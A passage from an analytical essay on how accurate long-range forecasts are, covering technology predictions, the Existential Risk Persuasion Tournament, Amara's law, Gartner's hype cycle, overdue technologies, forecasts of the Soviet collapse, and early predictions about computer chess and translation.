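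Kott and Perconti contrast their 0.76 with the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for forecasts more than ten years ahead, but the two tests are very different. Suppose someone in 1996 forecast a weapon for 2020, and it was ready in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success because the weapon existed by the deadline. Under Fye and colleagues' 30% rule, it would be a failure because the weapon didn't appear between about 2013 and 2027. This difference may explain much of the gap between the two scores. It is easier to predict that something will exist by a late deadline than to predict roughly when it will appear. That is true of any event, so it doesn't show special insight into the future.

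Selection also raised the military forecasts' scores somewhat. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to judge, and they did not count technologies that appeared but nobody had forecast. Some of the statements contradict each other. For example, one source said there would be no electromagnetic guns on ground or air platforms, and another said an aerial gunship would carry one. One of the two had to be wrong, and the other had a good chance of being right. Such pairs make the average a poor guide to any single forecaster's skill. They may also help explain why their category, weapons that hit targets in direct view, had the lowest score, 0.50.

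Kott and Perconti also give a more flattering figure, that 89% of forecasts pointed to areas where research had made progress and was still active. A weapon that engineers were still trying to build counts in the forecaster's favour here, so this figure has the same weakness as any undated forecast.

A smaller study of forecasts with a deadline gave a result similar to the 0.76. In 1981, researchers wrote 18 scenarios for mental health care, and experts expected nine to happen and nine not to. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time. Because half the predictions were that something would not happen, the forecasters could not score well just by expecting every new idea to succeed.

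### Nuclear weapons, borders and distance

Longer-range forecasts are not always much less accurate. Open Philanthropy looked at the scores underlying *Expert Political Judgment* and found a smaller drop in accuracy than Tetlock's description suggests. He has said that the experts' accuracy declined toward chance about five years out. For forecasts one or two years ahead, the experts' probabilities were typically about 15 percentage points away from how often the events happened. For longer forecasts, mostly three to five years, the gap was about 16 points. The share of the variation in outcomes that their forecasts captured fell from about 16% to 13%.

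Tetlock and colleagues provided a much longer test in 2023, when they scored 25-year forecasts on slow-changing matters such as nuclear weapons and borders. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, reports how well forecasters told the countries apart. The score is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the event happened than to one where it didn't, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect.

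On nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.97 for forecasts over 25 years, and generalists scored 0.89. The best score on border changes was 0.86, for forecasts only five years ahead, so borders were harder to forecast over five years than nuclear weapons were over 25. The specialists' lead on nuclear weapons also grew with the length of the forecast. Knowing that a country has the scientists and the motive to build a weapon may help more over 25 years than over five, because the programme has more time to succeed.

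This is better evidence than Mullins's that people can know what will happen without knowing when, because the forecasters gave probabilities and knew the deadlines. But the score measures only whether they ranked the countries correctly. A forecaster who doubled every probability would get the same score, and so would one who expected a test in year 2 when it came in year 24. The follow-up suggests that most of the questions may have been easier than those in other tournaments.

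### A tournament in which the errors went both ways

People who made old forecasts often didn't know that anyone would check them. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament by paying for accuracy and persuasive arguments. The contest ran from June to October 2022 and covered threats to humanity and related technologies. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) took part.

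By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that participants had expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. These are the average probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
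| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The olympiad question asked for a year, so a participant could have been sure that an AI would win gold and still have been badly wrong about the date. A forecast of 2.3% for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. All four results depended on the same rapid progress in language models, so they are not four separate failures.

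Participants made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they expected faster progress than occurred. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much, and experts 60 times. No single correction, such as adding five years to every forecast, would have helped with both AI and climate technology. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, so they were closer on AI but further off on hydrogen and carbon capture. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

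Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individual participants failed to beat two simple rules. One rule assumes that nothing will change, and the other extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or about unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that assumes no change can score well in ordinary years, but it will never predict a breakthrough or a disaster.

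The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term dangers to trust. They compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with the risks that participant expected by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. This may mean that skill at forecasting the next three years does little to predict accuracy about the rest of the century, but 38 questions are too few, and too closely related, to measure individual skill well. More questions will have answers in 2030, when the organisers can repeat the comparison with forecasts made eight years ahead.

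## Technologies that arrived on the wrong date and technologies that never arrived

By 2024, green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air were far behind what the tournament's forecasters had expected. The missed forecasts are consistent with both the supporters' view that these technologies are late and the sceptics' view that they may never be cheap enough to matter. Some older technologies arrived decades after their predicted dates, while others, promised by people who died long ago, still have not arrived.

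### Amara's law

Defenders of an overdue technology often quote Amara's law, which says that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara ran the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* dates the wording to 1978, but it may be older. *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, by the science writer Matt Ridley, quotes Paul Saffo, a forecaster who worked for Amara from 1984. Saffo guesses that the first version is in a report from the 1960s or 1970s, and says that Amara thought of it as an observation and was uncomfortable when people called it a law.

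The idea itself is older than 1978. In his 1965 book *Libraries of the Future*, the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider repeated "a modern maxim" that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. Bill Gates's 1996 version compared two years with ten, according to WIST (2023), an online collection of quotations.

Licklider's maxim is about what people can get done, and Amara's law is about a technology's effects. Neither is about whether a technology will arrive. People can underestimate a technology's long-run effect only if it has one, so anyone who uses Amara's law to defend an overdue technology is assuming that it will arrive, which is the point in dispute.

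The law also doesn't specify how long the short run lasts. Ridley suggests that people expect too much of an innovation in its first ten years and too little over twenty, and get it about right at fifteen. The examples don't fit this well. Ridley counts the internet from William Gibson's 1984 novel *Neuromancer*, which imagined a world of linked computers, and says the idea looked overrated about fifteen years later. That was roughly when the economist Paul Krugman wrote that it would be clear by 2005 or so that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. Counting from the first web pages, around 1990, would put the fifteen-year point in 2005 and make the rule look better. Forecasters can't use the rule to predict when something will happen, because the result depends too much on the starting date they choose.

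### Frictions and complements

The economist Shane Greenstein explains both halves of the law in *Amara's Law* (Digitopoly, 2026). In the short run, engineers overlook the dull obstacles between a working invention and its users. A hospital or a bank has to approve the purchase, check that the product works with its other systems, train its staff and persuade people who prefer the old way. Designers often learn what customers want only by trying to sell to them. VideaHealth, whose software finds cavities in dental X-rays, discovered that dentists especially liked its coloured overlays because they could show them to patients reluctant to have a filling.

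In the long run, people build products, services and legal arrangements around an invention. MP3 compression made music files small enough to send over the internet, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted them, but there was no legal way to sell them on a large scale. Record companies, courts and technology firms spent years working out licences and payments. Apple's iPod and iTunes store came out of this, and streaming subscriptions followed. Someone who judged digital music by the lawsuits and falling revenues after Napster could reasonably have called it a disappointment.

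Greenstein writes that the early result is delay, not failure, because people eventually overcome the frictions. That is true of digital music, but music is an example because it succeeded. Many other products ran into the same purchasing departments and reluctant staff and never got past them.

Electric power in factories is the best-documented case of a long delay. The economic historian Paul David used it in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, to explain why computers had not yet made businesses noticeably more productive. According to History News Network, light bulbs were available by 1879 and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet in 1900 there was little sign that electricity was making businesses more efficient.

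The reason was the layout of the factories. A steam-powered factory had one engine, which drove all the machines through belts running at the same speed, so owners stacked the work on several floors around it. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor changed little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order that suited the work, in a one-story building with better light. But this required a new factory, and few owners wanted to tear down an old one that still made money.

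According to Devine (1983), steam engines supplied about 80% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories around 1900, electricity had overtaken steam by 1920, and electric motors supplied about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one. The effect on productivity came later and more suddenly than the change in shares. For about three decades before 1919, American manufacturers' output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. At those rates, it rose by at least 63% in that decade, compared with at most 35% over the previous three.

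A forecaster who predicted in 1885 that electricity would drive most factory machinery within twenty years would have been about fifteen years too early. The forecast would have looked bad by 1905, although factories were already using electricity and its use was spreading.

### Late arrivals and an early one

In a poem of 1791, the physician Erasmus Darwin predicted that steam would soon "Drag the slow barge, or drive the rapid car" and carry a flying chariot through the air. Sixteen years later, in 1807, Robert Fulton's steamboat began a regular service on the Hudson River. The car took longer. Richard Trevithick developed a steam locomotive in 1802, but by 1814, when George Stephenson was assembling his first one, most people thought the idea impractical, Ridley writes. One problem was that the engines broke the brittle iron rails, which stronger rails solved. In 1830, steam trains began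 carrying passengers between Liverpool and Manchester.

The steam-powered flying chariot never became practical. A steam engine's boiler and water weigh too much for the power it produces, and petrol engines got aircraft off the ground first. Darwin was equally enthusiastic about all three machines, so a reader in 1800 could not have told from the poem which one would fail.

The forecast for video calling had a clearer deadline. Executives at AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, expected customers to have a million Picturephone sets by 1980. The company showed the Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and began a commercial service in Pittsburgh in 1970. A set cost $160 a month, well over $1,000 in today's money, with only half an hour of calls included. Subscribers could see only other subscribers, and there were never more than about 500, so a new customer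 had hardly anyone to call. AT&T abandoned the service during the 1970s.

Skype added video in 2006, when it already had tens of millions of users. The signed date error was roughly +26 years if the forecast event is a million people making video calls, but the forecast was wrong altogether if the event is a million Picturephones. Video calling succeeded after the Picturephone failed because by 2006 people had bought computers and broadband for other reasons, so a video call cost them almost nothing extra.

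Forecasts of driverless taxis have been slightly early or badly wrong, depending on what counts as arrival. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people could ride in self-driving cars within five years. In August 2015 such cars topped the research firm Gartner's annual chart of overhyped technologies, as Korosec (2015) reported in *The most hyped emerging technology of 2015*. The next year, Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. Waymo, which began as Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. Brin was about three years too early, while Zimmer's forecast had still not come true in 2026, five years after its deadline.

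By then, though, driverless taxis clearly existed. Waymo's service covered 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The next month it let anyone with the app hail a ride in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo gave about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Hubbard also found that nearly half the miles its cars drove in the state that quarter had no passenger aboard, and that remote staff helped a car about four times for every hundred rides. With so many empty miles and some human help still needed, it is less clear how cheap driverless taxis can become.

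Ridley had applied Amara's law to self-driving cars in a column written after AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players. He predicted many gloomy reports about the cars ten years later, and sudden success ten years after that. The gloom came early, in the first years of the 2020s, and by the time he had expected it, Waymo was expanding fast. Ridley predicted the right order of events, but Amara's law does not specify when they will happen.

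In October 1903, the New York Times forecast that powered flight might take a million years or more, but the Wright brothers flew that December. The writer reasoned from how long evolution must have taken to give birds working wings. Two days earlier, the most famous attempt had failed when Samuel Langley's government-funded machine dropped into the Potomac River. Better evidence was available from the Wrights' gliding experiments, which Wilbur had twice described to a society of engineers in Chicago. Their 1902 glider could already turn under control, and it mainly lacked a light enough engine and a good propeller. Someone who had read those lectures might not have predicted a flight by December, but would very likely have expected one far sooner than the Times did.

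Amara's law doesn't account for such cases, because people *under*estimated short-run progress. They also underestimated it for Clarke's communications satellites and in recent forecasts about AI and mathematics.

### Predictions that stalled or failed

In the late 1960s, US officials expected airlines to need about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Boeing planned for this by putting the cockpit of its 747 above the main deck, so that the plane could load cargo through its nose once passengers had moved to faster aircraft. Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner in 1971. Britain and France built Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. Only two airlines bought it, and they flew 14 aircraft between them.

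Noise was one obstacle to supersonic passenger travel. The Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1973 after surveys showed that people worried about the noise (Maharishi, 2026, *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*). But the ban can't be the whole explanation, because it didn't apply over the ocean, and Concorde flew between New York and London for a quarter of a century without attracting another buyer. Most travellers preferred cheaper tickets to faster flights. Concorde also burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a 747, and oil became far more expensive just before it entered service.

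In June 2026 the agency proposed replacing the ban with a limit on noise. A Boom Supersonic test jet has become the first independently developed jet to fly faster than sound, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026). But no airline has carried passengers at that speed since 2003. Anyone who forecast in 1965 that supersonic airliners would enter service was right, but the service ended, and the forecast that they would replace ordinary airliners has been wrong for decades. An occurrence forecast therefore needs to state how widespread the technology must be and for how long.

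Commercial fusion has stalled for longer. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. Experimental reactors released useful amounts of it for about a second in the 1990s. In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules out of a fuel pellet by delivering 2.05 megajoules to it with lasers, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. No fusion plant was supplying electricity to customers in 2026, 51 years after Bhabha's deadline.

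The main obstacle has been physics. A gas hot enough for fusion is unstable and loses heat faster than the early researchers hoped. Money mattered as well. A US government plan of 1976 gave several dates for a demonstration reactor, depending on the budget: about 1990 with the most money, about 2005 with much less, and possibly never with the least. Even if a fusion plant works in 2040, it will have to compete with solar power, which hardly existed in 1976 and keeps getting cheaper, so the plant might not be worth building.

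Henry Ford predicted the flying car without giving a date. "You may smile," he said in 1940 of a combined aeroplane and motorcar, "but it will come." In one sense he was right by 1949, when Moulton Taylor flew the Aerocar, a car with detachable wings. The government certified it in 1956, but Taylor built only about half a dozen. A flying car carries extra weight both on the road and in the air because it needs wings as well as road safety equipment, and its owner needs a pilot's licence and a runway. Someone who could afford an Aerocar could instead buy a better car and a better small plane.

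More recent plans have been for electric air taxis. In 2017 Uber hoped to offer commercial flights in 2023, but in 2020 it handed the project to Joby Aviation. Joby and its rivals were still developing air taxis in 2026. Air taxis don't drive on roads, so their success would not quite make Ford right, though many people would probably say that flying cars had arrived late. Ford gave no date and did not define the machine, so people could still count whichever one comes closest as the one he forecast.

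The use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation was among the four worst-rated of the hundred forecasts in Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list, according to Muehlhauser. The technique was physically feasible. The United States carried out 27 nuclear tests for such purposes between 1961 and 1973, and one freed natural gas from rock in New Mexico, but the gas was radioactive and nobody wanted to buy it. The programme ended in 1977. Drillers later learned to crack the same kinds of rock with high-pressure water, so there is now even less reason to revive the programme.

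Another of the four was cheap and reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles. The obstacle was that an attacker can add warheads and decoys for less than the defender pays to stop them, so attackers respond to better defences by improving their attack. The United States does have ground-based interceptors, but each costs tens of millions of dollars, and they are meant to stop only a handful of missiles from a country like North Korea.

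The other two forecasts were about human hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months or years. Doctors can cool patients by a few degrees to protect the brain, but nobody can put a healthy person into hibernation, although no law of physics rules it out. It is hard to say what evidence Albright's judges could have used to decide whether to rate these forecasts "Not Yet" or "just wrong".

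### How often hyped technologies recover

People who defend a disappointing technology often point to Gartner's hype cycle, a curve on which expectations rise quickly, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climb slowly to a plateau of ordinary use. Gartner has published one for emerging technologies since 1995. David Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrencies, traces the curve to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who noticed that publicity for a technology peaks well before it becomes useful but did not assume that every technology would become useful. Gartner now says that innovations often take three to five years to complete the cycle, "but some fall off along the way".

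The best available count of how many hyped technologies fail to recover comes from The Economist, which tracked the technologies on Gartner's charts over time in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (August 2024). Perhaps a fifth of them went through excitement and disappointment to widespread adoption. Of those that fell into Gartner's "trough of disillusionment", about six in ten did not rise again. If rising again means widespread adoption, the two estimates imply that about half of all the technologies fell into the trough, since 40% of a half is a fifth. Many others, such as cloud computing, became common without a crash.

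The base rate for recovery from the trough is therefore about 40%. That is well below the near-certainty that the curve suggests, but much too high to treat disappointment as proof of failure. The 40% may be slightly too low, because some of the six in ten that have not recovered could still do so. AI went through "winters" in the 1970s and 1990s after periods of enthusiasm, and a count made in 1995 might have put it among the failures.

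Others who checked the charts reached similar conclusions. The investor Michael Mullany examined every Gartner chart of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that the typical technology does not follow the curve (quoted in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*). The opening of his article, in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), describes the first chart, from 1995. It included object-oriented programming, which is now commonplace; "emergent computing", which has vanished; and speech recognition, which looked almost ready but took decades more. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for the cycle in Gartner's own databases and found inconsistencies.

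*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), however, cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies, most of which moved through all five stages of the cycle. The choice of technologies may account for some of the disagreement. Gerard points out that Gartner drops technologies from later charts and adds others partway along the curve. The smartphone, for example, first appeared in 2006, already recovering from a peak that no earlier chart had shown. Anyone who follows only the technologies that stay on the charts will find that most complete the cycle.

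All these counts are limited by their reliance on Gartner's charts, which mostly cover information technology. The 40% figure is therefore a poor starting point for forecasting fusion, though it is a reasonable one for home robots. The charts also include marketing terms that can disappear when the underlying product gets a new name.

### What happens when people forget the failures

Mullany blames the popularity of the hype cycle partly on survivorship bias. To see how much this bias can matter, suppose forecasters predict that each of 100 technologies will be in wide use within twenty years. Thirty years later, 20 have arrived on time, 20 have arrived late and 60 have not arrived. If people remember nine in ten of the forecasts about technologies that arrived but only one in ten of the others, then 36 of the 42 forecasts they remember (86%) are about technologies that arrived, although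 only 40% of the technologies did.

| | All forecasts | Remembered forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived on time | 20 | 18 |
| Arrived late | 20 | 18 |
| Not arrived after 30 years | 60 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 42 |
| Share that arrived | 40% | 86% |
| Share of missed dates that were only late | 25% | 75% |

Forgetting more than doubles the apparent success rate of forecasts about whether a technology would arrive, from 40% to 86%. It has an even larger effect on what a missed date seems to mean. Three out of four technologies that missed their date in the full record had still not arrived ten years later, while three out of four in the remembered record were only late. Someone who knew only the remembered forecasts would conclude that forecasters are usually right about what will happen and wrong about when.

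The full record could still change. If 10 of the 60 missing technologies arrive in the next thirty years, half of the hundred will have arrived, and about 38% of the missed dates will be for technologies that were only late. But that correction is small compared with the distortion. The invented proportions are fairly close to those of the real forecasts in Mullins's archive, where about 70% of the failures were about events that had not happened at all.

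### Signs that could have told late from never

The most useful questions about an overdue technology are what is holding it up and whether that obstacle is shrinking at a measured rate. In 1970, video calls needed too much expensive electronics and network capacity, but the cost of electronics was already falling fast. An engineer could have extended that trend to estimate roughly when video calls would become cheap. Nobody had a similar trend for sonic booms or for the weight of a car with wings.

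It also helps to know whether people would want the technology if price and law were not obstacles. Napster's users broke the law to get digital music, which was good evidence that a legal version would sell. AT&T had no such evidence for the Picturephone. Fosdick advised looking for early users who can say that a technology worked for them. By that test, electric motors were promising in 1890 and nuclear mining never was. The test is more reliable for a product than for the idea behind it, however. Someone who applied it to the Picturephone in 1975 would have correctly concluded that the product would fail, but wrongly concluded the same about video calling.

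A forecaster should compare a new technology with what its rivals will be like when it arrives. Supersonic airliners had to compete with the 747, which made ordinary flights much cheaper while Concorde was in development. A technology can improve steadily and still fall further behind if its rival improves faster.

Sometimes a decision holds up a technology, and whether it arrives late or never then depends on politics. The American ban on supersonic flight over land lasted 53 years before officials proposed lifting it, and no technical trend would have predicted either the ban or the proposal. Funding decisions can hold up a technology in the same way. The 1976 fusion plan tied each date to a budget, so it showed in advance what level of funding would turn a late reactor into one that never came. Later readers could see that the budget had stayed low and stop expecting a reactor in 1990.

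These signs come from cases whose outcomes are already known, so they probably look more reliable than they are. Home 3D printers became cheap and worked well enough, but most households still don't want one. In 1975, neural networks had few users and little funding and would have failed most of the tests, but they now underlie nearly all of AI.

A sign of recovery would be more useful if someone had counted how often it appears among failures as well as successes. Suppose that falling costs were twice as common among technologies that recovered from the trough as among those that didn't. Finding them would raise the chance of recovery from 40% to 57%, which might be enough to justify another year's funding but not to conclude that the technology will succeed. The factor of two is a guess, because nobody seems to have made the count.

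## Predicted outcomes reached by unforeseen routes

AT&T correctly forecast that people would make video calls, but it expected them to use Picturephones, not computers they had bought for other reasons. Some people think a forecaster in this position saw what was coming and got only a detail wrong, while others think that being wrong about the cause shows the forecaster was lucky. The collapse of the Soviet Union is a good test of these views because several people forecast it and said why it would happen.

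### Four forecasts of the Soviet collapse

In July 1947 the American diplomat George Kennan argued in Foreign Affairs that the United States should patiently contain Soviet expansion, which would promote tendencies that must eventually lead to "either the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power". Kennan (1947) pointed to an exhausted population, an economy that had neglected almost everything except heavy industry, and the lack of a settled way to transfer power between leaders. He also argued that because the Communist Party allowed no rival organisations, a split within it could turn Russia overnight from one of the strongest countries into one of the weakest. Kennan imagined ten to fifteen years of containment but did not say that the system would break up in that time.

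In *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, published in a London quarterly in late 1969 and as a book in 1970, the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik predicted when the regime would collapse and described in detail how. According to Time's *An Apocalyptic View of Russia's Future*, he expected China to start a war "somewhere between 1975 and 1980", once it had enough nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union would look to Washington for help, but the Americans would already have come to terms with China. A long guerrilla war would tie down the main Soviet forces in the Far East. Germany would then reunite, Moscow would lose Eastern Europe, and the non-Russian republics would break away. Amalrik expected the regime to collapse between 1980 and 1985.

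The sociologist Randall Collins worked from a general theory of how states gain and lose territory, whose principles Brzechczyn sets out in *O dwóch prognozach upadku realnego socjalizmu*. Large, rich states tend to expand, and so do states with natural frontiers and few neighbours. States with enemies on many sides tend to fragment, and an empire falls apart if holding its territory costs more than it can afford. Russia had grown from a sheltered position at the edge of Europe, but by the Cold War it faced strong enemies on several sides. Collins counted 478 million people in the Soviet bloc, against 493 million in NATO countries and 960 million in China. The Soviet bloc's output was about $1.0 trillion and NATO's was $3.8 trillion.

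Collins concluded in 1980 that the Soviet Union would break up along the borders of its fifteen republics, which already had their own governments on paper. He thought the break-up would begin only after a military defeat or a political crisis, and then speed up. He did not expect a popular revolution to cause it, because the police and the propaganda worked too well.

Sources differ on the timing Collins forecast. Brzechczyn quotes him as expecting the fragmentation to last through the 21st and 22nd centuries, while Tsirel (2017), in *Two forecasts by Randall Collins*, reports that he forecast a collapse within 30 to 50 years. Lipset and Bence (1994), in *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism*, quote him as calling extensive decline very likely before the 21st century. These may be different stages of one process, but they would score very differently as forecasts.

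Lipset and Bence think the most accurate forecast came from the journalist Bernard Levin, in the London Times in September 1977. Levin expected the change to come from model officials who had privately stopped believing in the system. A few would reach the Politburo, the Party's top committee, and others would follow, until one day they looked at each other and realised they no longer had to pretend. He expected no gunfire in the streets and no general strikes. Levin thought it neither possible nor useful to guess the date, but offered 14 July 1989, the 200th anniversary of the storming of the Bastille, "for neatness' sake".

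### Scoring them

Mikhail Gorbachev, who had spent his career in the Communist Party, became its leader in 1985, relaxed censorship and later allowed contested elections. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989, and Germany reunited in 1990. Hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991 and failed, and by the end of December the Soviet Union had split into fifteen countries. China never attacked, and Gorbachev had visited Beijing in 1989 to restore normal relations.

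The date errors below run from the nearest end of each forecaster's range to 1991:

| Forecast | Whether | When | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennan, 1947 | Right, but "mellowing" would also have counted | No deadline to score | Largely right about a split in the Party |
| Amalrik, 1969 | Right | +6 years | Wrong about the war, right about nationalism |
| Levin, 1977 | Right | +2 years, for a date he did not mean seriously | Largely right |
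| Collins, 1980 | Right | −19 years, if he meant 30 to 50 years | Right about the borders, partly right about the cause |

The outcome was the easiest part of Kennan's forecast to get right. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors released most of the prisoners in the labour camps, and a reader in 1960 could have called that the mellowing Kennan had predicted. Kennan was more impressive on the mechanism. He wondered whether rivals for the leadership would one day seek support from the Party's inexperienced rank and file. Boris Yeltsin went further and sought support from the voters, who elected him president of Russia in June 1991, and he used the position to help dissolve the Soviet Union.

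Collins was right that the break-up would accelerate, but it took about two years, not generations. Tsirel thinks that overextension was an important cause but that the economy mattered more, because Marxist theory had promised that socialism would outproduce capitalism.

These four forecasts look more impressive together than they should, because people remember them for being right. Lipset and Bence also describe a fairer sample, a 1969 book in which six of fourteen writers on the Soviet future thought collapse was a serious possibility, though not soon. Forecasts made closer to the event were not much better. In 1987, nearly all Western specialists expected Gorbachev's reforms to leave the Communist system in place.

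The sociologist Daniel Bell had explained why the route would be hard to foresee. In a passage that Lipset and Bence quote, he wrote that analysts can chart slow social changes but often fail to predict the decisions of rulers. An economist in 1980 could see that Soviet growth was slowing, but could not foresee that the Party would choose Gorbachev five years later or what he would do.

### Chess and translation

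In a speech in November 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, pioneers of artificial intelligence, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it (*Heuristic Problem Solving*, 1958). They expected computers to succeed with heuristics, rules of thumb like those that let people consider a few promising moves and ignore the rest. Newell wrote his programs, including one for chess, to model the human mind, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997). Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess expert who had read about Newell's chess program and laughed at the forecast.

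Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 30 years later than predicted. It examined about 200 million positions a second, using hundreds of chips that IBM designed only for chess. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) points out that computers had become vastly more powerful by then.

The selective approach also worked later. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second, because it used a neural network to choose which moves to examine. There were therefore at least two routes to superhuman chess, and the one that resembled Simon and Newell's came second. AlphaZero also learned to judge moves by playing against itself, not from programmers who had studied people.

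The chess forecast is the most famous of four in the speech. Two others were that a computer would prove an important new theorem and that one would write music that critics admired. Computers have done the first and arguably the second, both decades later than predicted. The fourth was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. This forecast depended most on the idea that minds and programs work alike, and it has not come true.

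Forecasts of machine translation went wrong in a similar way. In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English using 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led Georgetown's side, said machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years. He expected researchers to achieve this by adding rules and words, but languages turned out to have too many exceptions for this to work. In 1966 a committee advising the US government saw no prospect of useful machine translation soon, and most of the funding disappeared.

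In the late 1980s researchers at IBM tried a different method, giving a computer the English and French records of the Canadian parliament and having it estimate how likely each word was to be the translation of another. Google released a free translator based on such statistics in 2006 and began switching to neural networks in 2016. Measured against the 2006 release, Dostert's forecast was 47 years too early. But the US Air Force had been using a rule-based system to skim Russian scientific papers since 1970. If that counts as translation in an important field, he was only 11 years too early and was right about the method.

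### Five routes and one obstacle

An outcome is always at least as likely as any single route to it, but people often judge otherwise because a detailed story is more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the next year. They asked another group how likely both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations were. The second group gave higher probabilities, although both events can't happen unless relations break off.

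Several unlikely routes can together make an outcome likely. If five independent routes each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

The figure is lower if all five routes have to get past the same obstacle. In each row below, every route still has a 30% chance overall, but more of the risk is shared:

| Chance that the shared obstacle goes away | Each route's chance if it does | Chance that at least one route works |
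|---|---|---|
| 100% (no shared obstacle) | 30% | 83% |
| 80% | 37.5% | 72% |
| 50% | 60% | 49% |
| 30% | 100% | 30% |

Extra routes cannot raise the chance of the outcome above the figure in the first column. In the third row, fifty routes instead of five would raise the chance only from 49% to 50%.

When routes share an obstacle, the failure of the expected route should make forecasters less confident in the others. If the five routes are independent and one fails, the chance that another works is still 76%. In the third row, that chance drops from 49% to 28%, because the failure is evidence that the obstacle is still there.

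The routes to a Soviet collapse had an obstacle of this kind in the soldiers and police who defended the regime. War, economic decline, nationalist revolts or a succession struggle could each have brought it down, but probably only if those forces stopped defending it. Soviet tanks had crushed attempts at change in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Once it was clear that Gorbachev would not send tanks again, the governments of Eastern Europe fell within months of each other. The coup of August 1991 failed after troops did not storm the Russian parliament. Kennan and Collins had both identified the obstacle. Kennan thought everything depended on the Party's unity, and Collins expected strong separatist movements only after the central government had weakened.

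### Luck, or a pressure common to every route

If an engineer forecasts that a bridge will collapse from rust, and a barge then knocks it down, the forecast seems to have come true by luck. On a mailing list, the sociologist Sanderson (1995) agreed that Collins had predicted the Soviet collapse, but suggested that the prediction "may be a piece of luck", because overextension might not be the right explanation.

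Defenders of such forecasts can reply that the rust may still have mattered, if a sound bridge would have survived the barge. The engineer would then have been right about the weakness and wrong only about what would make the bridge fail. Amalrik has some claim to this defence because, according to Lipset and Bence, he also wrote that any event that undermined stability at home would be enough to topple the regime. Because he wrote this in advance, his case is stronger than that of an expert who thinks of it only after the expected war fails to happen.

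But Amalrik's claim was too strong. Before it fell, the Soviet Union survived years of war in Afghanistan, the deaths of three leaders in less than two and a half years, and the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Anyone who believed that a single shock would be enough to bring it down should have become less confident after each of these.

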